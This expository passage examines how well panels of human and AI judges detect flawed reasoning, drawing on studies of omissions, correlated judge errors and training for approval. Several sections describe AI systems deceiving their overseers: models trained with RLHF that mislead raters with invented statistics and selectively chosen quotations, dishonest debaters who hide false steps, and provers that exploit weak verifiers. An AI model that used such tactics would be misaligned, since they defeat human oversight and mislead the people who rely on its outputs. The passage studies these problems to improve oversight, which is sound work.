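In all of the studies above, people judged proofs written by other people. Park and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, instead tested how readers respond to AI reasoning. They showed 800 online workers chains of reasoning about moral questions. Some chains were clean, and others contained an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination (something the AI system had made up). The last two columns below show what a panel of 11 and a very large panel would do if votes were independent and every item of a given kind had the average rate for that kind.

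| Chain of reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Chance that a panel of 11 rejects it | Verdict of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | about 0.3% | approves, correctly |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 23% | approves, wrongly |
| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 87% | rejects, correctly |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 91% | rejects, correctly |

The error-reporting rates for omissions are almost exactly those that make majority approval so misleading. Workers reported errors two and a half times as often in chains with an omission as in clean ones, yet a majority would usually approve both. Workers detected contradictions and hallucinations more than half the time, so a majority would usually catch them. A developer who took an equally weighted average of the detection rates for the three kinds of flaw would get 58% and might conclude that a large panel was safe.

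Probably fewer workers noticed the flaws than these figures suggest, since some report errors even in clean chains. If 15.5% of the workers who missed the planted flaw also reported an error of some kind, the share who really noticed the flaw is

$$\frac{r-0.155}{1-0.155},$$

where $r$ is the share who reported an error. This gives about 28% for omissions, 60% for hallucinations and 63% for contradictions. The votes would be the same, but a developer who asked workers to name the error would get fewer useful answers than the vote count implies.

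Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions, probably because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but finding an omission requires some idea of what a complete argument would contain. If the rest reads smoothly, nothing prompts the reader to look for more.

But omissions are not always hard to see. Fourteen of the 18 Loughborough students rejected the argument with a missing step, twice as many as rejected the converse argument. The first argument was only five lines long, and the missing step was nearly the whole proof. The converse argument had no visible gap in its algebra but went in the wrong direction. How easily ordinary readers notice a flaw may therefore depend less on whether something is missing than on whether the argument looks complete.

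Experts may also let an omission pass because they can often fill it in themselves, as the professors in Weber's study did when they recalled the theorem about primes. This is harmless if the missing step is true and routine, but dangerous if the expert supplies a reason that the AI system did not have or assumes that an omitted case works like the others. None of the proof studies tested this directly, but it would explain how a panel of specialists could be excellent at catching false statements and much weaker at noticing missing ones.

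Each worker saw a single item, so detection rates for individual items are unknown. As with the earlier arithmetic slips and missing cases, the 39.4% average could include some omissions that a large panel would catch and others it would miss.

The averages do limit how many items could have been misleading. If they are accurate and every item counts equally, at most 79% of the omissions can have had a detection rate of one half or more, since $0.394/0.5=0.788$, so at least a fifth must have been misleading. By the same reasoning, as many as 62% of the contradictions could have had a rate of one half or less, even though their average was 69%. People catch visible contradictions more easily on average, but a majority may still miss a particular one.

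These results are limited evidence about proofs because they concern moral reasoning, which has no standard of validity as strict as the one in mathematics. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a missing consideration is a flaw. Some workers who reported no error may have noticed the omission and thought it unimportant, as some mathematicians did with the missing step. A test with mathematical solutions would avoid part of this problem if the researchers stated in advance what a complete solution must contain.

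### Longer proofs and expert labour

Proofs at the frontier of mathematics are much longer than the arguments in these experiments, and experts are less certain about them. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports and other documents from peer review. Mathematicians acknowledge that peer review does not guarantee that a published proof is correct, though they value the extra certainty it brings. Referees sometimes disagree about whether an argument is a proof at all. The 20 mathematicians detected all three elementary flaws, but this is weak evidence about how they would do with a long and difficult proof.

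The same problem affects test sets for AI mathematics. *Hard2Verify* relied on long annotation and repeated review rather than three quick votes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, and can convince the others once they find it. Together they find it 78% of the time. If they voted without seeing each other's objections, a majority would reject the item only 35% of the time. A carefully reviewed test set can therefore have accurate labels even if a majority of its annotators would have missed many of the flaws on a first reading.

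The final labels do not show how often that would have happened. To measure it, the builders of a test set could ask several annotators to judge each AI-written proof separately and save their verdicts before any review. Comparing those verdicts with the final labels would show how often annotators caught each flaw that the reviewers eventually found. This would overestimate how often annotators catch flaws if some flaws escaped every round of review, since nobody would count those as misses.

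## Do panels of AI judges make the same mistakes?

AI judges now do much of the rating that people used to do. They cost less than people and can judge the same item repeatedly, so developers often take a majority vote across several judgments from one AI judge, or across one judgment from each of several judges. The competence condition applies to these judges as it does to people.

One score that relies on such a vote is CoT-Pass@k. An older score, Pass@k, gives the chance that an AI system reaches the right answer at least once in k attempts, so a lucky guess counts as much as a good solution. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if an AI judge also approves the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT), usually by a majority of three judgments. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether the judge notices bad reasoning.

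They took 720 solutions with correct answers, which two small Qwen3.5 models had written for mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four damaged copies of each. The first had a single wrong number in the middle. The second lacked the last quarter of the reasoning but still gave the right answer. The third had undamaged reasoning but a wrong final answer. In the fourth, the wrong answer also replaced the right one wherever it appeared in the reasoning.

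Three AI judges each rated every version three times. They were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, a smaller model that CoT-Pass@k uses as its judge. The table shows how many solutions each judge accepted in at least two of its three ratings.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
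| Last quarter missing | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge's verdicts. V4-Flash rejected 6.9% of the solutions with a wrong number and 7.1% of the undamaged ones, so its votes didn't indicate whether a solution contained this error. Changing the number of approvals required doesn't help in such a case. If all three judgments had to approve, V4-Flash would still accept 90% of the solutions with a wrong number and 89% of the undamaged ones.

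It is debatable whether one wrong number is a real flaw. On four of the five sets of problems, the typical solution was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers did not check whether later steps depended on the altered number. If those steps still used the original value, a lenient teacher could treat the wrong number as a typo. A missing last quarter may not be a real flaw either, since an AI system may have reached its answer earlier and spent the rest of the text checking it. However, the researchers told the judges to check computational accuracy and to decide whether the reasoning was free of errors.

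V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more solutions when the wrong answer appeared throughout than when it appeared only at the end, even though more of the reasoning was wrong. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning matched the answer, which it does when both contain the same mistake. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the consistent wrong answers that were within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those that were more than twice the correct value. R1-distill showed no preference for consistency and accepted most wrong answers, whether they appeared throughout or only at the end.

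### Right answers with bad reasoning

None of these judges was a leading model, and stronger models do better. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine models 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Every solution had the expected answer but faulty reasoning. Some lacked an essential step, some had steps in random order, and some argued in a circle. Others relied on a necessary fact that the researchers had removed from the problem. The instructions included examples showing that such solutions should lose marks.

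OpenAI's o1 detected only 25% of these flawed solutions and GPT-5 detected 52%. The best of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, detected 83%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model detected at least 97%, so the models weren't simply reluctant to reject solutions. They gave full marks to at least 90% of the sound solutions.

Like people, the models caught some kinds of flaw much more often than others, which the average over all flaws doesn't show. They caught most circular arguments, but many had trouble with steps in the wrong order, and all did poorly when an essential step was missing. Process reward models, which developers train specifically to score individual steps, had the same weakness. The three that Sun and colleagues tested, along with one other judging model, detected between 18% and 49% of missing steps. A large panel of any one of these models would probably approve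 most solutions with a missing step.

The judges' explanations suggest one reason. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The flawed solution subtracted 20 from 60 and then gave the right answer, 25, without subtracting the 15. The model DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing step but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done it mentally. The professors in Weber's study also filled in gaps for authors they trusted.

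Some of these verdicts are defensible. In another problem, someone has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution used invented principles, such as a "Law of Categorical Consistency", to assert that there must be 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. But the solution did include the fact that 20 plus its double is 60, which a teacher might accept as a check of the answer, even though it is a poor derivation. The steps in random order were also all present and correct, so a reader could reorder them.

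Sun and colleagues also tested whether the right answer was influencing the judges. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and increased the final answer by 1 without changing the reasoning. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to rejection, depending on the model. This shows that the verdicts depended heavily on the answer, but a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution. The judges' failure to apply the grading rules when the answer was right is stronger evidence that they relied too much on the answer.

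Judges also tend to overrate reasoning with several missing steps. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked three models from 2025 to score how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave 57% of the solutions a 3 or a 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 75%. If a score of at least 3 counts as approval, a majority of these judges would usually approve solutions that were missing most of their middle steps.

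Some of the deleted steps may have been routine enough for a reader to do without, so Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 score each solution again with the deleted steps in view. The average score at the 70% level was then 2.2, compared with about 3 when the judges saw only what was left. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, so these scores are not an independent standard. But they suggest that the judges often failed to notice important omissions, as the online workers did with AI explanations of moral questions.

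### Errors that AI judges catch

AI judges do much better when they know which step to check. In another part of the same study, a model rewrote one step in each of the 450 solutions so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. The judges saw the earlier steps and had to say whether the next one followed. They also judged the original, correct step.

| Judge | Detected the rewritten step | Rejected the correct step |
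|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

These rates satisfy the competence condition on average. They also support the hope that misleading items are rarer when judges assess small pieces, since these judges had only one short step to check and knew which one it was.

When the judges had to search the whole solution, they still reported an error in 88% to 94% of flawed solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of sound ones. A large panel of judges with GPT-4.1's average rates, 89% on flawed solutions and 55% on sound ones, would reject everything. The judges identified the step containing the error in only 56% to 68% of the flawed solutions, so they probably rejected some of these for the wrong reason.

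The wording of an error also affects how easily judges detect it. The erroneous steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It detected 93% of errors that changed only a number, but 81% of those that reworded a step more freely while keeping its general topic. A reworded step can sound reasonable even if it doesn't follow from the earlier lines, whereas a wrong symbol can contradict one of them directly. The few errors that all three judges missed were mostly reworded steps.

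Results on harder proofs are similar. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on AI-written Olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

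Even the lowest of these figures implies that the judge rejected more than half of the flawed proofs. If it accepted every correct proof, a balanced accuracy of 76.6% would mean that it rejected 53.2% of the flawed ones. If it accepted fewer correct proofs, it must have rejected more flawed ones. So on average, all six models met the competence condition for real errors in difficult proofs, which supports the optimistic view. But the average doesn't show how many individual errors fooled most judges.

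The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by about 13 percentage points. Naik and colleagues found that judges of all sizes commonly missed errors in two ways: they repeated the proof's faulty argument and accepted it, or they invented a justification that the proof lacked. In one case, a judge supplied the missing part of an incomplete case analysis and then approved the proof. An AI judge that is good at solving problems may therefore fill gaps in a proof without noticing them.

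### Asking the same judge again

Repeated judgments from one AI judge differ from a panel's because they all come from the same model reading the same text under the same instructions. If each judgment starts afresh, Condorcet's theorem applies to each item separately, so the majority of many judgments will almost always be the verdict this judge gives that item most often, right or wrong.

The results for V4-Flash show how little new information a second or third judgment can add. On solutions with a wrong number in the middle, all three judgments agreed about 94% of the time, nearly always on approval. If the chance of approval had been 93% for every solution, they would have agreed only about 81% of the time. The chance must therefore have varied between solutions, and for most of them approval was almost certain.

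Taking the majority of repeated judgments reduces some errors and increases others. The single-judgment rates here are calculated from the number of solutions that received at least one, two or three approvals. A single judgment by V4-Flash would have accepted about 24% of the solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, while the majority accepted 18%. For solutions missing their last quarter, acceptance rose slightly, from 84% to 85%. In both cases the majority strengthened the judge's usual verdict, which was to correctly reject the solutions with wrong answers and to mistakenly accept the incomplete ones.

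When a set of items contains both kinds, overall accuracy can rise and then fall as votes accumulate, as it did for the raters who caught 40% of flaws. In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, an early study of systems that call a language model many times and take the most common answer, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that more calls first improved results on several language tasks and then made them worse. They attributed this to a mix of easy and misleading questions.

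The formula for adding two raters shows when this happens. Suppose a share $a$ of the items is easy, with competence $p_1$ above one half, and the rest are misleading, with competence $p_2$ below one half. When the number of votes grows from $k=2h+1$ to $k+2$, overall accuracy changes by

$$\binom{k}{h}\Big[a(2p_1-1)\big(p_1(1-p_1)\big)^{h+1}-(1-a)(1-2p_2)\big(p_2(1-p_2)\big)^{h+1}\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain on easy items, and the second is the loss on misleading ones. Both shrink as votes accumulate, but the term shrinks faster for the items on which the judge's competence is further from one half. If the judge is very good on easy items and only slightly worse than chance on misleading ones, the gains run out while further votes still add losses.

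For example, suppose each judgment has a 85% chance of being right on 70% of the items and a 40% chance on the other 30%. A single judgment is then right 71.5% of the time, and a majority of three is right 76.3% of the time. Accuracy peaks at 77.8% with seven judgments and falls to 70.6% with 101, which is worse than a single judgment. A developer who tried one, three and seven judgments would see accuracy improve each time and could easily conclude that a hundred would be better still.

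Accuracy can also fall at first and recover later as votes are added, if the judge is nearly always wrong on misleading items and only slightly better than chance on easy ones. A trial with a few votes is therefore a poor guide to accuracy with many, unless the developer tracks easy and misleading items separately.

### Panels of different judges

Using several different models avoids repeating one judge's mistakes only if the models miss different errors. The counts that Mittal and Arike give for their 450 rewritten steps offer a way to check this. GPT-4.1 missed 78 of them, o4-mini missed 36 and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 24. GPT-4.1 was the only judge to miss 40 of the errors, and o4-mini was the only one to miss four. All three judges caught 359.

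These figures imply that a majority vote of the three judges would have missed about 40 errors and caught about 91%. That is slightly worse than o4-mini alone, at 92%, and clearly worse than DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, at 94.7%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently at the same rates, the majority would have missed only about 12. The main cause was that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both missed 23 errors that DeepSeek-V3.1 caught, and would have outvoted it each time. Both models come from OpenAI, which may partly explain why they missed the same errors.

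Mittal and Arike are more optimistic because only a few errors, probably between five and eight, got past all three judges. They estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%, which would work if a single rejection were enough to reject a step. But DeepSeek-V3.1 alone rejected 29.6% of the correct steps, so the combined false-alarm rate would be at least that high and could reach 51%. Majority rule discards useful information from the panel, but using that information would produce many more false alarms.

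Choosing judges from different companies may not keep them from making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a company or architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they shared neither.

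*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A panel built from the best available models may therefore have accurate judges with similar blind spots. AI judges in the study also favoured models similar to themselves. A judge that shares a blind spot with the system that wrote a proof is especially likely to miss the resulting error.

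This evidence applies only indirectly to panels of judges. Agreement on the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test suggests a shared misconception, but two judges who wrongly approve a step agree whatever their reasons. For a panel, the relevant measure is how often judges are wrong about the same step. Hossain and colleagues' study of ten AI judges is more directly relevant, and it found that the judges' errors overlapped enough to make the ten worth only a few independent judges.

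Shared instructions can also cause judges to make the same mistakes, and a developer can vary instructions more easily than models. Naik and colleagues found that one set of strict instructions made models accept hardly any flawed proofs but reject many correct ones. They then had an AI system search for different ways to ask the same question. One version had the judge look for false lemmas, and another had it check whether each conclusion followed. A third used the judge's habit of filling gaps to find them, by having it try to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs.

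Across 12 versions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B identified the error at least once in 135 or 137 of 140 flawed proofs (the paper gives both figures). No single version came close, and the most sceptical one found 108. The judge could therefore find most of these errors but did not use that ability under ordinary instructions. This result depends partly on another AI system, GPT-5 Mini, which described the error in each proof. The researchers checked 15 of its descriptions themselves.

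Naik and colleagues couldn't reject a proof over a single objection, because some of these versions rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. They used 12 judgments, five with a general set of instructions and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight were approvals. This meant that five rejections, about 42% of the judgments instead of half, were enough to reject a proof. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller Qwen3.5 model from 75.5% to 85.2%, about as good as the leading models. The method also improved the other three open models, although the researchers had tuned it on only one model.

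This is the best evidence so far that votes are informative but majority rule wastes some of the information. The gain came from combining varied instructions with a lower quota, and the researchers relied on human grades to choose both. The panel still missed some errors, so the method reduces the number of misleading items without eliminating them.

### Judges of a different kind

A panel could also include a checker that doesn't judge by reading. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built one for logic problems. An AI model translates each step into formal notation, and a program called a theorem prover tests whether the step follows logically. They compared the verdicts of this checker and three ordinary AI judges with those of human experts. Unlike the checker, the AI judges saw reference proofs.

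| Judge | Agreement with experts on steps | Agreement with experts on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary AI judges | 77% to 87% | 71% to 84% |
| Checker with a theorem prover | 98% to 99% | about 95% |

A theorem prover isn't influenced by a plausible conclusion and can't supply a premise that the author forgot to state. Its weak point is the translation into formal notation, where the AI model could silently repair a faulty step. The high agreement suggests this seldom happened here, but the problems were artificial and stated every premise. Ordinary mathematical writing leaves much more unstated, so it is harder to translate faithfully.

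People are the other obvious addition to a panel, and their judgments depend less on the final answer than those of AI judges. Sun and colleagues gave 195 American adults grade-school problems to solve and solutions to grade. The adults detected 80% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 75% of those with right answers. The AI models detected at least 97% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 25% to 83% of those with right answers, though on a set that included harder problems. The adults outperformed most of the models on flawed solutions with right answers, although they rejected 17% of the sound solutions.

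But people and models both did worst on missing steps, where the adults were close to chance. Adding ordinary readers to a panel of AI judges would therefore help more with steps in the wrong order than with missing steps. To find out how much, a researcher would have to collect verdicts from people and models on the same items and count the flaws that most people and most models missed. Average rates aren't enough, because two groups with similar rates could miss the same solutions or quite different ones.

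### How often a right answer has bad reasoning

The harm from these shared mistakes depends on how often AI systems reach right answers by bad reasoning. The problems in *LogicGraph* give some indication, because they include the true conclusion and the system has to derive it. For o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, 49% of the derivations were invalid, compared with 10% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Systems often invented an intermediate claim to reach the required conclusion. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for as many different derivations as possible.

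The difference greatly affects how reliable the same judge's approvals are. Suppose a judge accepts 48% of flawed derivations, as GPT-5 did in the tests where the answers were right but the reasoning was bad, and 95% of sound ones. If 10% of a system's derivations are flawed, about 5% of those the judge accepts are flawed. If 49% are flawed, about a third of the accepted ones are.

AI judges can't easily measure this share themselves. In the study of CoT-Pass@k, Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the solutions with correct answers from an older generation of models and 95% of those from a newer one. The newer models may reason better, or their bad reasoning may look better, and a judge that accepts damaged solutions as readily as undamaged ones can't tell which.

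The final score makes this problem even harder to see, because CoT-Pass@k counts a question as solved if the judge approves even one of the attempts with a correct answer, and the newer models often had dozens. With 64 attempts per question, requiring the judge's approval lowered the older models' scores by 19.7 points on average and the newer models' scores by only 4.1. The smaller drop doesn't show that the newer models reason soundly, because a judge that approved nearly everything would produce the same result.

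## Does training for approval make errors harder to see?

Screening a set of proofs removes the errors that are easy to spot, so the panel detects a smaller share of those that remain. Training a system on raters' verdicts can also lower the detection rate, because the system learns to make errors that raters are less likely to catch.

Suppose half of a system's flaws are visible, with a detection rate of 0.80, and half are hidden, with a rate of 0.35. The average is

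$$0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.35=0.575,$$

so the competence condition seems to hold. Training for approval then teaches the system to avoid the visible flaws. Only hidden ones remain, and the average detection rate is 0.35.

That fall is not necessarily bad. The table tracks 1,000 steps, 200 of them flawed before training. Eleven independent raters vote on each step, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

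| Effect of training | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Average detection rate | Steps approved | Flawed steps among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 100 | 0.575 | 886 | 86 (10%) |
| Removes the visible flaws | 0 | 100 | 0.35 | 985 | 85 (9%) |
| Removes 80% of each kind | 20 | 20 | 0.575 | 977 | 17 (2%) |
| Turns visible flaws into hidden ones | 0 | 200 | 0.35 | 970 | 170 (18%) |

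In the second row, the system has improved, and the panel approves about as many flaws as before because it would have caught the visible ones anyway. But the panel now catches only 15 of the 100 flaws that remain. In the last row, training has done harm, since twice as many flaws get through. A developer who looked only at the number of approved steps would see nearly the same large improvement in all three cases.

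The example assumes that training doesn't affect hidden flaws, which is false when hidden and visible flaws have the same cause. A system that doesn't understand when it may divide by a variable will make both obvious and subtle errors, and learning the rule would remove both. With these rates, the average stays above one half as long as fewer than twice as many hidden flaws as visible ones remain. If training removes 90% of the visible flaws, it must also remove more than 80% of the hidden ones to keep the average above one half.

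### The errors of stronger systems

Errors also become less obvious as systems become more capable, whether or not they are trained for approval. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

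The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap is not due to the stronger model failing only on harder problems. The weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible mistakes. A stronger model might overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so nothing later in the solution looked odd.

Suppose 20% of a system's solutions are wrong and the judge approves every correct one. If the judge detects 68% of the wrong solutions, 7% of the solutions it approves are wrong. If it detects only 17% of the wrong solutions, 17% of those it approves are wrong.

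The models differed in many other ways, so this is not a test of training for approval. The judge and the stronger model also belong to the same Qwen family and may share blind spots. But Zhou and colleagues found the same general decline for nearly all their judges, in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

### A test with people

To test this directly, researchers have to train a system on something like human approval and then ask people to judge its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means collecting human ratings, training a reward model to predict them, and then training the system to score highly on that model.

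The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The system chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the second.

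For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated human judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other the preferences of users who compare chatbots on a public website. For APPS, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the system for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

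Training increased raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the first reward model, 23.5 with the second, and 18.3 on APPS. Whether a majority would still catch the errors depends on the absolute rates, which the table gives as detection rates. Its last two columns again assume independent votes with the same detection rate for every item.

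| Task and reward | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training | Panel of 11 rejects, before | Panel of 11 rejects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 73% | 15% |
| QuALITY, chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 59% | 8% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 93% | 56% |

On QuALITY, raters' error detection rate fell from above one half to below it in both versions, so adding raters would have helped before training and hurt afterwards. On APPS, the rate after training was too close to one half to tell which side it was on, because the study used only 250 problems. These rates may also overstate detection, because Wen and colleagues counted raters who were exactly 50% confident as disagreeing with the system. Detection would be lower if unsure raters approved by default.

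The researchers calculated these rates only on questions the system got wrong both before and after training, so the fall did not come from training that fixed the easy questions and left the hard ones. The system presented its wrong answers differently, and visible flaws became hidden, as in the last row of the earlier table. Its arguments contradicted themselves less often and used invented statistics or selected quotations that raters found convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests.

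Adding raters might not help if they all test programs in the same way. In one case, the original program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the raters wrote. Ten students who all try small, simple inputs, like the professors who checked a formula on small numbers, could therefore all approve the worse program.

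Raters used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs, so their mistakes were not simply due to less effort. A system trained on correctness itself misled raters far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

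### Whether the experiment represents ordinary training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. On QuALITY, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model could do little except guess and defend its guess.

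Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used chatbot preferences. With roughly the original setup, reward again rose without a rise in accuracy. They then gave the system and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original result was sensitive to details of the setup.

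On APPS, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They didn't rerun the programming task or the version of QuALITY that used judgments of arguments.

The original design exaggerates a real problem, since a rater with three minutes for a long passage can't check everything, while the reward model can't check anything. According to Chandna and colleagues, the first author explained that human judges in earlier work also lacked full information. But a developer who accidentally trained a system with such a reward model would probably regard it as a bug, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary training.

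The criticism doesn't undermine the finding that human raters missed most of the trained system's wrong answers on QuALITY, but it gives good reason to doubt that competent developers would produce such a system unintentionally. Training for approval most plausibly favours persuasion when whoever gives the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and correctness when they can.

The corrected experiments also don't settle how visible the remaining errors are. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would have caught the 28% of answers that were still wrong. The training could be worthwhile even if those errors are harder to see than before. If raters had approved 46.7% of the wrong answers at the start, as in the original study, about 24 of every 100 answers would have been wrong but approved. After training, raters could approve 85%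 of the wrong answers without letting more through.

### Errors that no reader can locate

The hidden flaws discussed so far are ones that most raters miss but some catch. An argument can also contain an error that nobody can find, even knowing that the conclusion is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it while testing debate, in which two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

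Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater can deny that it has prime factors by picking a number $X$ and claiming first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$, then that it has none above $X$. At least one claim must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one was false could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

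Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worry more about physics questions, such as one about an iceberg. For every physics question they were studying, they believed they could construct a long false argument that was hard to distinguish from an honest one. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a claim that would support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater might say, but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many rounds, the argument mixes true and false claims, and neither side knows which are false.

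Dividing such an argument into small steps doesn't make a majority vote reliable. If one of 1,000 steps is false and nobody can tell which, each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. A rater who wants to be right about each step approves all of them, so the panel approves the whole argument, including the false step. If raters instead reject every long argument that could contain such an error, they also reject long arguments that are sound.

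Sometimes a rater could recognise the false step, but only by looking at it closely. A rater who checks 20 of the 1,000 steps at random would find it 2% of the time. Many raters could split up the steps if one objection were enough to reject the argument. Random checks work much better when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If an argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, 20 random checks of a failed argument will find a false step at least 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

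Asking for shorter arguments may not help, because they may not exist in a form that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system to judge can be too long to write out in a form that a person could check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes the main answer, a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the false step. One debater divides the problem into parts, and the other estimates how likely each claimed answer is to be correct. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the second debater can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Together, the estimates show that the whole argument is unreliable. A panel that can only approve or reject each part loses this information, because each part looks very likely to be true. The proposal is a mathematical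 result about idealised debaters, so how well it works for arguments in ordinary language remains to be shown.

### When sound work is easier to make convincing

Training for approval need not make errors harder to see if a system can win approval more easily by being right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested a way to create this condition using grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was sometimes rewarded for convincing solutions that were correct (the helpful role) and sometimes for convincing solutions that were incorrect (the sneaky role). The verifier then trained on both kinds.

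In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

The least readable solutions in this study came from a prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to get the right answer, not to win approval. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. A developer who replaces raters with an answer key could therefore make reasoning harder to check.

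But the successful method also needed an answer key, since the rewards depended on whether the solution was correct. The researchers also rewarded other provers only for convincing the verifier. These provers learned to score well with some of the smaller verifiers while getting fewer than 20% of the answers right. Larger verifiers, and verifiers from later rounds, were harder to exploit. Training for approval without an answer key is therefore much riskier when the verifier is weak.

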